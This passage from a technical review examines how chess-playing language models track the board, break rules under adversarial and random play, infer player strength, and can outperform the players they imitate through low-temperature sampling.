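Random games contain no resignations, so the model cannot have learned these false endings from resignations. A more likely cause is that random play spreads probability over many moves. In the example position after 3.d4 h6, no starting square has a probability above 5/36, or about 14%, under random play. If the model gave the end-of-game marker a probability of 15% in such a position, greedy decoding would end the game. A model trained on human games often gives its most likely move a probability well above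 15%, so a small error in the marker's probability matters less.

The search's success rate against this model falls from 97.2% to 44.5% if only illegal moves count. That is not far above its total success rate of about 39% against the Lichess model. The 44.5% figure is probably an underestimate, because a false ending stops the game before an illegal move can occur.

The least-expected-move opponent's success rates against the three models trained on random games (94.6%, 84.1% and 51.6%, from the smallest corpus to the largest) are similar to the random opponent's or lower. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that improbable moves are essentially random for the model. In the same breakdown, however, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 25.6% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 9.3% for the random opponent. Every legal move in a position is equally likely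 in a random corpus, so the model is wrong when it gives a legal move a very low probability. Playing such moves probably leads to positions for which the model has learned the rules poorly.

### Starting from random openings

The Lichess model does much worse when the game begins in an unusual position. Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones of 20, 40 or 60 plies, again using 1,000 of each length. None of these random openings appeared in the training set. The table gives the failure rates of the ordinary next-token model.

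| How White plays | Familiar opening | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's preferred legal moves | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Model's least expected moves | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Illegal-reply search | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity attribute these results to the kind of moves the model has learned. The model predicts moves that are good as well as legal, so it puts most of its probability on a few moves, and these lead back to positions like those in its corpus. White controls only half of the moves and has trouble leading the game far from such positions after a familiar opening, but a random opening starts the game far from them.

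The Lichess model trained on all the legal moves helps test this explanation, because it learned from the same positions but wasn't trained to prefer good moves. On ordinary test games, it makes about 0.2 illegal moves per 1,000, compared with 1.5 for the next-token model. Against the random opponent, its rate rises to about 2.3, and the next-token model's to only 1.9. The all-legal-moves model therefore loses its advantage when its own moves don't lead back to ordinary positions. This supports the explanation, although the all-legal-moves model also plays much longer games, and late positions may be harder.

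The random openings differ from the familiar ones in length as well as in kind. Some of the increase may come from starting later in the game, and Balogh and Jelasity report no test with familiar openings of 20, 40 or 60 plies to rule this out. The preferred-move results also fit the explanation poorly, because failures first fall from 28.7% to 20.3%. False endings caused most failures from familiar openings and may be less common after 20 random plies, but the results for random openings do not separate the kinds of failure.

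Balogh and Jelasity report these tests only for models trained on Lichess games. The results therefore show that the Lichess model is less reliable than it first appears, but not that a model trained on random games does better. In the main test, a model trained on random games already starts from random openings, because its openings come from its own corpus. The search succeeds against the model trained on 10 million random games 97.2% of the time, more often than against the Lichess model after 60 random plies.

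The ranking could reverse if only illegal moves counted as failures. The search forces an illegal move in 44.5% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess model's illegal-move rate may well be higher than that after 20 random plies, when its total failure rate is 66.7%. Erasiel's *chess-models* release contains all 48 models and 24 board probes from the study, so this comparison would require no new training.

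An engine may also lead a model into unfamiliar positions. *chessLLM*, an unreviewed personal model card, describes a model with 94.4 million parameters trained on Lichess games. When it played both sides, 99.22% of its 11,216 moves were legal, but it forfeited 24 of 60 games against Stockfish by making an illegal move. The card attributes the difference to Stockfish steering the games away from the training data. Some forfeits would be expected even at the self-play error rate of 0.78% per move. If errors were independent and the model made about 65 moves per game, it would forfeit 40% of games at that rate. Games against a much stronger engine are probably shorter, so unfamiliar positions may account for some of the forfeits.

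### Games longer than any in training

Balogh and Jelasity found that many GPT-2 models suddenly break down past the 150-ply training limit, most strongly those trained on large corpora with the all-legal-moves objective. These models' games against a random opponent often last that long because the models do not play to win.

This collapse accounts for much of the models' high failure rates. The all-legal-moves Lichess model fails in 91.4% of games against the random opponent, but illegal moves account for only 15.1 percentage points and false endings for 1.6. The remaining 74.7 points appear to come from output that does not form a move. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games fails in 67.3% of games, and such output seems to cause 41.6 points of that. Most of these failures probably occur after the 150-ply limit.

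A likely cause is how GPT-2 represents a token's place in the string. It learns a separate vector for each place and adds it to the token's own vector. The training games run to at most 150 plies, or about 300 tokens in UCI notation, so the model never learns useful vectors for later places. The board at ply 151 may be simple, but the input includes a vector the model never learned to handle.

LLaMA models instead use rotary position embeddings, which represent the distance between tokens by rotating their activations. Some of these models still produce legal moves after 150 plies, especially those trained on all the legal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the rotary embeddings are the reason. However, the LLaMA models' behaviour still changes clearly at 150 plies, and most of their failures come earlier.

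Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models lack an abstract board representation that works at every game length. The evidence supports this for strings longer than the training limit. But a model could track the board correctly for 150 plies and then fail because it cannot process later places in the string, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether it tracks the board in shorter games.

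### Which rules the models break

Balogh and Jelasity sort failures into seven kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | The starting square is empty |
| Opponent's piece | The starting square holds one of the other side's pieces |
| Immovable piece | The piece has no legal move, perhaps because others block it |
| Invalid direction | A rook moves diagonally |
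| Other illegal move | A piece jumps over another, or a king castles illegally |
| Malformed output | The tokens do not form a move, as in e8q |
| False ending | The end-of-game marker comes while play can continue |

Only the first two clearly point to an error in tracking the board. Most of the others can also come from misapplying a rule to a correct board.

Attempts to move immovable pieces and the mixed group of other illegal moves are among the most common failures for every model. Models trained on random games produce more false endings than models trained on human or engine games. The illegal-reply search causes more movement-rule errors than the other opponents do, so testing with random moves alone would miss some of these weaknesses.

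The pieces that models move illegally also vary with the training corpus. Models trained on random games or on all the legal moves have the most trouble with kings. Next-token models trained on the large human and engine corpora have the most trouble with pawns.

These counts do not measure how accurately a model follows each piece's rules, because they also depend on how often the model moves that piece. Random games last longer and reach positions with few pieces left, where king moves make up a large share of the choices. Legal king moves are also difficult to predict because an enemy piece on the far side of the board can make a square illegal. Pawns capture diagonally but otherwise move straight ahead, and UCI notation doesn't mark captures. A move such as e4d5 is normally legal only if d5 holds something to take, so a model that has learned to predict the capture could play it when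 the square is empty.

### A model that receives the board

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, report much better rule-following in unusual positions. Their 270-million-parameter transformer learned to predict the move Stockfish rates best. But its input is a description of the current board, so the study tests whether the model knows the rules, not whether it can track the position.

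The researchers started with about 528 million positions from Lichess games and removed some 2.5 million from the training set. These were all the positions in which a side had, through pawn promotion, more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers then tested the model on these and other positions absent from its training set, without restricting its output to legal moves.

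| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
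| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but leaves the pawns on their usual squares, so a familiar move such as e2e4 is legal in all 959 shuffled positions. The model still made an illegal move in about 34 of them. On the boards full of knights, it hardly ever chose Stockfish's move, but its move was legal nine times out of ten. Its ability to make legal moves therefore carried over to unusual boards much better than its ability to choose good ones.

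The model learned this from strong moves alone, without random games and without a list of legal moves as a target. Training on purposeful play can therefore teach a model rules that it can apply well beyond the training positions, at least when the input includes the board. The result also makes it more plausible that the Lichess move-string models fail after random openings partly because they lose track of the board. This evidence is indirect, because Mészáros and colleagues used a model three times as large, tested one move at a time and had no adversary searching for weak spots.

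This model is not sound either. It made no illegal moves in 1,000 ordinary positions, but it made an illegal move in 28 of the 1,000 positions with extra pieces, which came from real games. Its illegal moves in Chess960 positions are mostly irrelevant to this judgement because hardly any of those positions can arise in a normal game, where bishops cannot leave the back rank while all the pawns are at home.

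## How games of mixed strength teach a model to estimate the players

Two games can reach the same position in different ways. In one, both players make sensible moves throughout. In the other, White leaves the queen where Black could take it, Black doesn't notice, and White later moves it to safety. The position may not show that this happened, but a good predictor would predict more mistakes in the second game. A move-string model has the evidence to do this because its input includes every earlier move.

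Suppose that a corpus mixes several groups of players, and that group $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of them. Write $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ for the probability that this group chooses move $a$ after the move string $s$. The probability that a player belongs to group $k$, and the best prediction of that player's next move, are then

$$P(k \mid s) = \frac{w_k \prod_i \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_i \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)$$

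where the products run over the player's own earlier moves $a_i$, and $s_i$ is the string before each of them.

Some invented figures for the example opening show the gain. Suppose that half of all players are weak, and that after 3.d4 weak players reply h6 5% of the time and strong players 1%. Once Black has played h6, the probability that Black is weak rises from 50% to 83%. White now takes the pawn on e5. If Black recaptures with the knight, White's knight takes it and Black gets almost nothing in return. Suppose that 20% of weak players and 1% of strong ones make this mistake. A model that ignores h6 gives the blunder a probability of 10.5%, while a model that uses h6 to estimate Black's strength gives it 16.8%. When the blunder happens, the second model's loss is 1.78, compared with 2.25 for the first.

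In a corpus of random games, every player chooses moves in the same way, so all the $\pi_k$ are equal, the products cancel, and $P(k \mid s)$ stays at $w_k$. Estimating who is playing therefore doesn't help a model predict moves. In the Stockfish corpus, only Black's level varies from game to game, so a model can improve its predictions by estimating Black's strength but not White's.

A model can learn to tell players apart even when they are artificial and don't differ in strength. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, generated 5 million Othello games with four types of artificial player, each favouring one corner of the board. Each type chose the available square it ranked closest to its corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. In an example game by a top-left player, the model's predictions leaned towards that corner within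 the first three moves.

### A probe for playing strength

Lichess records the players' ratings, but Karvonen's models were trained only on the moves. Karvonen used the ratings to fit a linear probe for strength. The first version predicted White's exact rating from the activations between full moves 25 and 35, since earlier moves reveal little about a player. Its average error was 150 points, a modest improvement on the 215 points for a probe on an untrained network. Even a poor probe can have a fairly small error, because most games in the set fall between 1550 and 1900 and a guess near the middle is seldom far wrong. Telling a 1700 player from a 1900 player is also hard.

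Karvonen therefore gave up on exact ratings and used the probe only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model. On untrained networks of the same sizes, it reached 69.3% and 70.2%. Leaving out everyone in between makes the task easier, so we can't infer much from the 90.5% about how finely the model distinguishes between ordinary players.

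An untrained network may be too weak a baseline, because it doesn't compute the board state, which itself contains evidence of the players' strength. By tracking the board, a trained model could make that evidence easier for a probe to detect without estimating strength.

Baldwin used a stricter comparison in Othello. A probe for the four player types reached 99% on the model trained on their games and 93% on a model trained only on uniformly random games. The second model tracks the board, but its training gives no reason to expect it to represent player types. Discs gather in the corner that a player favours, so a probe can identify the player type from the position. The equivalent comparison in chess would fit a strength probe to a model trained on random legal games. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the 21-point gap between Karvonen's trained and untrained networks reflects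 an estimate of the players.

Probes decode player strength most accurately at the last layer and the board most accurately at earlier ones. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of strength, which then influences the move it selects. The difference between layers is limited evidence for this, because strength probes also became more accurate in the deeper layers of untrained networks, which Karvonen could not explain.

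### Adding strength to the activations

Karvonen tested whether the model uses its estimate of player skill by changing the estimate and observing the effect on the model's play. This requires a direction in the activations that runs from weak play to strong play. One way to get that direction is to subtract the probe's 512 weights for "low skill" from its 512 weights for "high skill".

The other method, called contrastive activations, needs no probe. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, again between moves 25 and 35, and took the difference:

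$$v_l = \bar{x}_l^{\,\text{high}} - \bar{x}_l^{\,\text{low}}, \qquad x_l' = x_l + \alpha\, v_l$$

The symbols $x$ and $\alpha$ mean the same as in the pawn deletion, and $l$ is the layer. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model play better and a negative one worse. The best setting for strengthening the 16-layer model's play was $\alpha = 0.1$ at layers 11 to 15. Karvonen added the vector to a fixed term in each of these layers, so it affects every character of the game, not only the middle moves it was derived from.

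The table gives the models' win rates against Stockfish's weakest level, with a draw counting as half a win. Each figure comes from 5,000 games. The random openings are 20 moves long.

| Model and opening | No change | Strength added | Strength subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
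| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

These results use contrastive activations. Using the probe's direction instead worked almost as well for the 16-layer model after random openings (42.2%) but less well for the 8-layer model (24.7%).

Steering the model toward stronger play helps only a little when games begin from the normal starting position. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the corpus, 1690, is above the model's own level. The model is already imitating players better than itself, so it has little to gain from imitating even stronger ones.

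Subtracting strength changes the win rate much more than adding it does, but general damage to the model could also lower the win rate. Karvonen accepted only changes that left over 98% of moves legal. If errors were independent, a 98% rate would still mean an illegal move in more than half of 40-move games. The increases in win rate from adding strength are better evidence, because random damage seldom makes a model play better.

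### Lost board or weak players

The unchanged 16-layer model scores 69.6% of the possible points from a normal start and only 16.7% after 20 random moves. By the Elo formula, that is a drop of about 420 rating points. One explanation is that the model has learned the patterns of familiar games and loses track of the board in unfamiliar ones. Another is that it still tracks the board but estimates that both players are weak, because strong players don't open with random moves. Since it is trained to predict the next move, not to win, it would then predict and play a weak player's moves.

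*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* compares the second case to early text generators such as GPT-3. GPT-3 often answered nonsensical questions with nonsense, but it could reply sensibly when the prompt encouraged it to object to such questions.

Karvonen checked the second explanation by running the strength probe on 4,000 games with random openings. The probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill, as expected if the explanation is correct. But the probe has only two possible outputs, and Karvonen fitted it on ordinary games. It might classify any game that looks unlike those of strong players as low-skill, regardless of the model's estimate of the players' skill.

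The win rates are stronger evidence. Adding the strength vector raises the 16-layer model's win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%. This recovers half of the lost percentage points and about 230 of the 420 lost rating points. The vector contains nothing about the particular position, so it can't supply the locations of the pieces. It is also added only from layer 11 onwards, so the first ten layers compute exactly what they did before, at every point in the game. The later layers may finish some of the board tracking, since the board is most readable around layer 12, but the model must already have had much of the information it needed for better moves.

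The comparison between the two models also suggests that both imitate the same weak players after random openings. The larger model leads by 20 percentage points from a normal start, but the two are almost level after random openings, at 16.7% and 15.7%. When Karvonen adds strength, the larger model leads again, by 12 points. A common floor could also explain why the two are almost level, but both fall much lower when Karvonen subtracts strength, so neither had reached the floor.

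The experiment lacks a control for how orderly the positions are. Strong players' positions are more orderly than weak players', so the vector may partly work by making the activations resemble those from ordinary games. The player-type experiment in Othello gives a reason to suspect this, because it suggests that a direction for the player may also encode part of the board state. When Baldwin added the direction for another corner, the decoded board changed immediately, although no disc had moved, and then returned to normal over the following layers. The model's top-ranked move switched to the new corner in some cases, but the previous top move still ranked above the other legal moves, and larger additions made the output incoherent.

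### Does a random opening spoil any player's advantage?

Part of the model's decline may have a simpler cause. Random moves often leave one side winning before the real game begins, so the better player would win less often, whoever it was. This can't explain why the model fell far below 50%, because luck of that kind pulls results towards 50%. It was still worth knowing how much random moves reduce a better player's usual advantage.

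Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam in an online discussion, reported a control in which two levels of Stockfish played each other. Each figure is the stronger level's win rate over 5,000 games, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

| Match | Normal start | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

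Level 2 keeps its full advantage over level 0 after 20 random moves, so the openings alone don't explain the model's fall, and something about the model must contribute. The second match is harder to interpret because the stronger level does better after a random opening. Karvonen was unsure how to explain this, but noted that the stronger level always played White and that a random position might favour whoever moves first.

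Stockfish receives the exact position and searches ahead from it, so it doesn't need a memory of the moves or familiarity with the kind of position. The control therefore can't show which of these the model lacks.

About half of the drop in score after a random opening remains unexplained. With strength added in both cases, the 16-layer model scores 72.3% from a normal start and 43.2% after a random opening. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the model generalises poorly to such games or the addition is too crude to bring out all its ability.

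Poor generalisation could mean that the model misplaces some pieces, as the rise in rule-breaking after random openings suggests for a similar Lichess model. Or the model may track every piece correctly but have little basis for choosing a move, because no strong player in its corpus ever faced such a position. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues, which receives the board directly, also found Stockfish's move much less often in shuffled positions.

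In Karvonen's Stockfish corpus, the games against a random mover break the link between strange positions and weak players, so they could help separate these causes. If inferring weak players causes much of the loss, the model trained on that corpus should show a smaller loss after a random opening than the Lichess model. But the Stockfish model would also have had more practice in such positions, so the strength probe would have to confirm that it still estimated the players to be strong.

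### Models tuned to single players

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started from Karvonen's 16-layer Lichess model, which reads move strings one character at a time. They made ten copies and trained each further on one grandmaster's games, counting only that player's moves in the loss. They then joined the five best copies into a single model, with a small network that selects which copies to use at each step.

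A player's identity helps predict their moves, even among players of similar strength. Nine of the ten tuned copies predict their own player better than the other copies do on average. The copy trained on Anish Giri's games, for example, predicts 49.3% of his moves in unseen games, while the other copies average 45.4%.

All ten copies also play better than the model they came from. Against the weakest Stockfish level, the original model scores 54.1%, and the copies score between 57.8% and 65.6%. These scores are not comparable with Karvonen's 69.6%, because here a single illegal move loses the game. Each grandmaster's collection has between about 1,200 and 11,000 games, compared with 16 million in the Lichess corpus. So little extra training probably teaches the model less new chess than it brings out skill the model already had, much as adding the strength vector does. Some of the improvement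 may also come from games that Frisoni and colleagues extended. When a player had resigned and a quick forced mate existed, they used Stockfish to continue the game to checkmate, which could have taught the copies to finish won games.

The same paper states that chess language models adapt to the quality of the moves so far, predicting weaker moves after weak or implausible ones and better moves after strong play. The second explanation requires this, but the statement comes from the paper's survey of earlier work, not from its own results. It follows a reference to a 2023 blog post by Nicholas Carlini about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general text model from OpenAI that plays chess about as well as a skilled human. According to the survey, such models solve puzzles much better when they receive the full history of the game as well as the position. The history may help because it shows that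 the players are good, or because it resembles the game records that the models learned from. Karvonen's experiments remain the more direct evidence.

### A model that is told the rating

The second explanation assumes that a model can contain the information needed to play a good move and still output a bad one because a weak player would play it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined this in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves. Maia-2 takes the board position as input rather than a move string, along with the side to move, castling rights and any en passant square. It also receives each player's rating as one of 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so it doesn't have to estimate strength. Jiao and colleagues could therefore change the rating while keeping the board and the model's weights the same.

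They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model's first choice is a blunder at the lowest rating and switches to the engine's best move as the rating rises. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then fitted linear probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders.

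The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied between ratings. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, its activations still encode the threat.

The model may not use everything a probe can decode when it chooses a move, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the good moves. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last step, which turns 1,024 activations into move probabilities. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they retrained only on activations from the highest rating, without any beginner settings.

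The recovery is limited because each retrained output step handled positions involving one of 71 facts, and did worse than the original on other positions at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions that Maia-2 can solve at a high rating. The result therefore doesn't mean that Maia-2 retains a strong player's knowledge of every position at the beginner setting.

In another test, amplifying internal features linked to the relevant fact, without changing the weights, raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations in general. Karvonen's strength vector still needs a control of this kind.

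Maia-2 makes the second explanation more plausible by showing that a model can imitate a weak player without losing information about the position. It can't show whether Karvonen's model still tracks the board after 20 random moves, because Maia-2 never has to reconstruct the board from the moves. For the same reason, it would be useful to test Maia-2 from the same random openings at a fixed high rating. It wouldn't have to reconstruct the board or estimate the players' strength, so any remaining drop in performance would come mainly from the unfamiliar positions.

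## Why low-temperature sampling can beat every player imitated

A model that predicts weak players perfectly and samples its moves from those predictions will play about as weakly as they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that the same model can outscore every one of them if it samples at a low temperature. They call this transcendence and report it for models trained on low-rated Lichess games. How well the proof explains the chess results depends on its premises, especially the one about how players' mistakes are distributed.

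### Perfect imitation gives an average score

Suppose that $k$ players supply the games, and write $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ for player $i$'s move probabilities. Zhang and colleagues assume that in every position each player is equally likely to be the one who moved. The moves in the corpus then follow the mixture

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, next-token training arrives at exactly this mixture, because no other prediction has a lower average loss.

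A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how good a move is, for example by the chance of winning after it. The score of a player, or of a model, is the average reward over a set of test positions $D$:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\Big]$$

Transcendence means that the model's score is above $\max_i V(\pi_i)$, the score of the best player. Beating the average player is not enough.

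At a temperature of one, the model plays the mixture itself. The score is linear in the move probabilities, so

$$V(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i V(\pi_i)$$

The model's score is the average of the players' scores, so it can't exceed the best player's score. This would also be true if the players had unequal shares, as long as each share stayed the same in every position, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it either.

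### Lowering the temperature

The usual way to apply a temperature $T$ is to raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale:

$$\bar\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)^{1/T}}$$

In the example position after 3.d4 h6, dxe5 wins a pawn, while Ba6 and Bxh6 are blunders that lose a bishop. Suppose players A and B each play dxe5 40% of the time, and the rest of the time A plays Ba6 and B plays Bxh6. If dxe5 earns a reward of 1 and the blunders earn 0, each player scores 0.4 on average.

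| | Ba6 | dxe5 | Bxh6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Player B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mixture, $T = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mixture, $T = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Mixture, $T = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Most probable move | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both players blunder more often than not, but they blunder in different ways, so the good move, dxe5, has the largest share of their combined choices, at 40%. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote. The name is a little loose, since 40% is not a majority and each player splits one vote among several moves. If A and B voted only for their favourite moves, dxe5 would get no votes.

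The general result holds because the model's score approaches the score from always playing the most probable move as $T$ falls towards zero. If that limiting score is above the best player's, so is the model's score at every low enough temperature. The converse holds because those temperatures include $T = 0$, where the model always plays the most probable move.

The result does not prove that the most probable move is better than the best player's choices. Suppose the best player finds the good move in 90% of positions and the vote finds it in 80%. A low temperature might then raise the model's play well above the average player's but not to the level of the best player's.

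The formula in the paper differs from the usual rule, because it applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves:

$$\frac{\exp(\bar\pi(a \mid s)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(\bar\pi(b \mid s)/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this formula does not return the original distribution. With only the three moves in the table, dxe5 would get 0.36 instead of 0.40. With all 36 legal moves it would get 0.04, because a move that neither player ever makes still adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the sum. But as $T$ approaches zero, both formulas put all the probability on the most probable move, and the proof relies only on this limit. When describing their experiments, Zhang and colleagues call a temperature of one the original distribution, which fits the usual rule.

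### Shared mistakes

Now suppose that both players prefer the same blunder, Ba6, and play it 60% of the time and dxe5 40%. The mixture has the same move probabilities as either player. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of dxe5 falls from 0.40 to 0.31, at $T = 0.1$ it falls to 0.02, and a program that always takes the most probable move never plays it.

This can happen even when the players only partly agree. If B plays Bxh6 35% of the time and Ba6 25%, the mixture gives Ba6 a probability of 0.425, more than it gives dxe5.

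Human players often make the same mistakes. Maia, a predecessor of Maia-2, consists of nine networks, each trained to predict human moves at a different skill level. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time, even when the player makes a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing. In one position, the networks predict that players below a rating of about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6. A model trained only on those players might well choose b6 every time at a low temperature.

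A University of Toronto page on Maia distinguishes such predictable mistakes from random ones. Lowering the temperature removes the random mistakes and makes the predictable ones more frequent, so the net effect depends on how common each kind is and how much it weakens play. The proof can't determine the net effect for any particular group of players.

### One erratic player is enough

Zhang and colleagues also show that transcendence doesn't require several players. Their single noisy player makes a random move with probability $\rho$ and the best move otherwise. With 36 legal moves, one of them best, and $\rho = 0.9$, the best move has a probability of

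$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{36} = 0.125$$

and every other move has 0.025. This player finds the best move only once in eight positions, yet a model that imitates the player perfectly and always takes the most probable move finds it every time. Real people are somewhat erratic too. Maia Chess, the project's website, notes that the same person might choose a different move on seeing a position twice.

Another of the paper's propositions concerns specialists who each play perfectly in one subset of positions and at random in the rest. With ten specialists and 36 legal moves, one specialist plays the best move in any given position and the other nine move at random, so the best move again has a probability of 0.125. The training data look the same as those from the single noisy player, and low-temperature sampling works for the same reason.

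So the argument requires mistakes to be spread over many moves. Differences between players are one source of that spread, and the only source when each player is consistent. In a small experiment outside chess, Zhang and colleagues had five artificial experts sort 10,000 points into ten classes. Each expert applied a distorted copy of the true rule and would always repeat the same mistakes. A linear model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

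Zhang and colleagues describe diverse data as a necessary condition. That agrees with the single-player result only if "diverse" refers to the moves, not the number of players. They measure diversity by the entropy of the moves in a position, but entropy can be equally high whether the variety helps or harms. If Ba6 had a probability of 0.4 and dxe5 had 0.3, the entropy would be the same as in the original example, but a low temperature would favour the blunder.

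### From the proof to real games

The proof assumes that the training data cover every position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is extremely unlikely in chess after about move 15, and Maia Chess reports that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. For such a position, the corpus contains one move by one player. A model that had memorised the corpus would give that move nearly all the probability, and low-temperature sampling would play it even if it was a blunder. Sampling can act as a majority vote in these positions only if the network pools moves from similar ones.

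To support this idea, Zhang and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of one model's last-layer activations. On the map, very similar openings lie close together, and decided positions lie apart from them. This suggests that the model groups related games, but it doesn't show that the players' mistakes within a group cancel out.

Notation can also change which move a model chooses at a low temperature. The proof treats a move as a single choice, but the models of Zhang and colleagues write PGN one character at a time. In the example, both blunders begin with B, so the mixture gives "B" a probability of 0.6 as the next character and "d" only 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "B" and must then play a blunder. In UCI notation, the moves start from f1, d4 and c1, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a model that predicts squares would pick d4 and play the pawn capture. Two models that had learned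 the same players perfectly in different notations could therefore play differently at a low temperature.

Another gap is that the proof scores positions separately, whereas a rating comes from whole games, in which each move affects later positions. For example, if winning takes both a good opening and a good endgame, a player who always manages only the opening and another who always manages only the endgame will never win. A model that chose one of them at random for each phase would get both phases right a quarter of the time. Even sampling at a temperature of one could therefore beat the best player over whole games.

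### If the model infers who is playing

That last result depends on the model switching freely between players. A model that infers strength or style from the earlier moves, as the probes on Lichess models suggest, would tend to stay with one kind of player. Suppose that it infers the player only from that player's own moves, using the weighting described earlier, with $w_i$ as player $i$'s share of the corpus. Its move probabilities then multiply over a game to give

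$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_i w_i \prod_t \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ are its own moves and $s_t$ are the strings before them. This is the same as drawing one player at the start and imitating that player throughout. Against any given opponent, the model's average result at a temperature of one is then the weighted average of the players' results. It can't beat the best of them. The limit no longer strictly applies if the model also uses the opponent's moves as evidence.

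At a low temperature, identifying the player can make the model play worse. Let $w$ now be the probability that White is player A. The mixture gives Ba6 a probability of $0.6w$ and Bxh6 a probability of $0.6(1-w)$, while dxe5 stays at 0.4. The good move, dxe5, is the most probable only while $w$ is between one third and two thirds. Once A becomes more than twice as likely as B, the most probable move is A's blunder. The model's own good moves need not change $w$, since both players choose dxe5 equally often.

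Inference helps when it gives more weight to whoever is better in the position at hand. Zhang and colleagues note that such weighting might allow transcendence without a low temperature, but they leave the analysis to later work. ILEED, an earlier method introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), uses this weighting deliberately. It treats each demonstrator as a mixture of the best policy and random moves, much like the single noisy player, and estimates how large the random part is. The training data must identify who made each move but need not include that person's skill level.

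In one simulation, ILEED learned from three demonstrators, each an expert at one of three tasks. ILEED outscored the best demonstrator, 0.70 to 0.44, when the demonstrators acted correctly 1% of the time on their other two tasks and randomly otherwise. The best demonstrator did better, 0.90 to 0.86, when they acted correctly half of the time on those tasks.

Beliaev and colleagues also applied the method to Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns. They divided the players into five groups by rating, and the estimated expertise rose with each group, though only from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest. The method still assumes that mistakes are random, so a blunder that most players make could look like the best move, and players who avoid it could look less expert.

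### Denoising, selection and generalization

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists several ways an imitator can surpass its sources, including averaging out noise, drawing on specialists and interpolating between different people's knowledge. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) defines three similar routes and tests each with simulated experts. The experts write short texts based on a network of about 54,500 invented facts, and a language model then has to complete the facts.

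Denoising, the vote described above, requires experts who cover the same material and make uncorrelated errors. In the test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model fine-tuned on their texts answered over 80% of the questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

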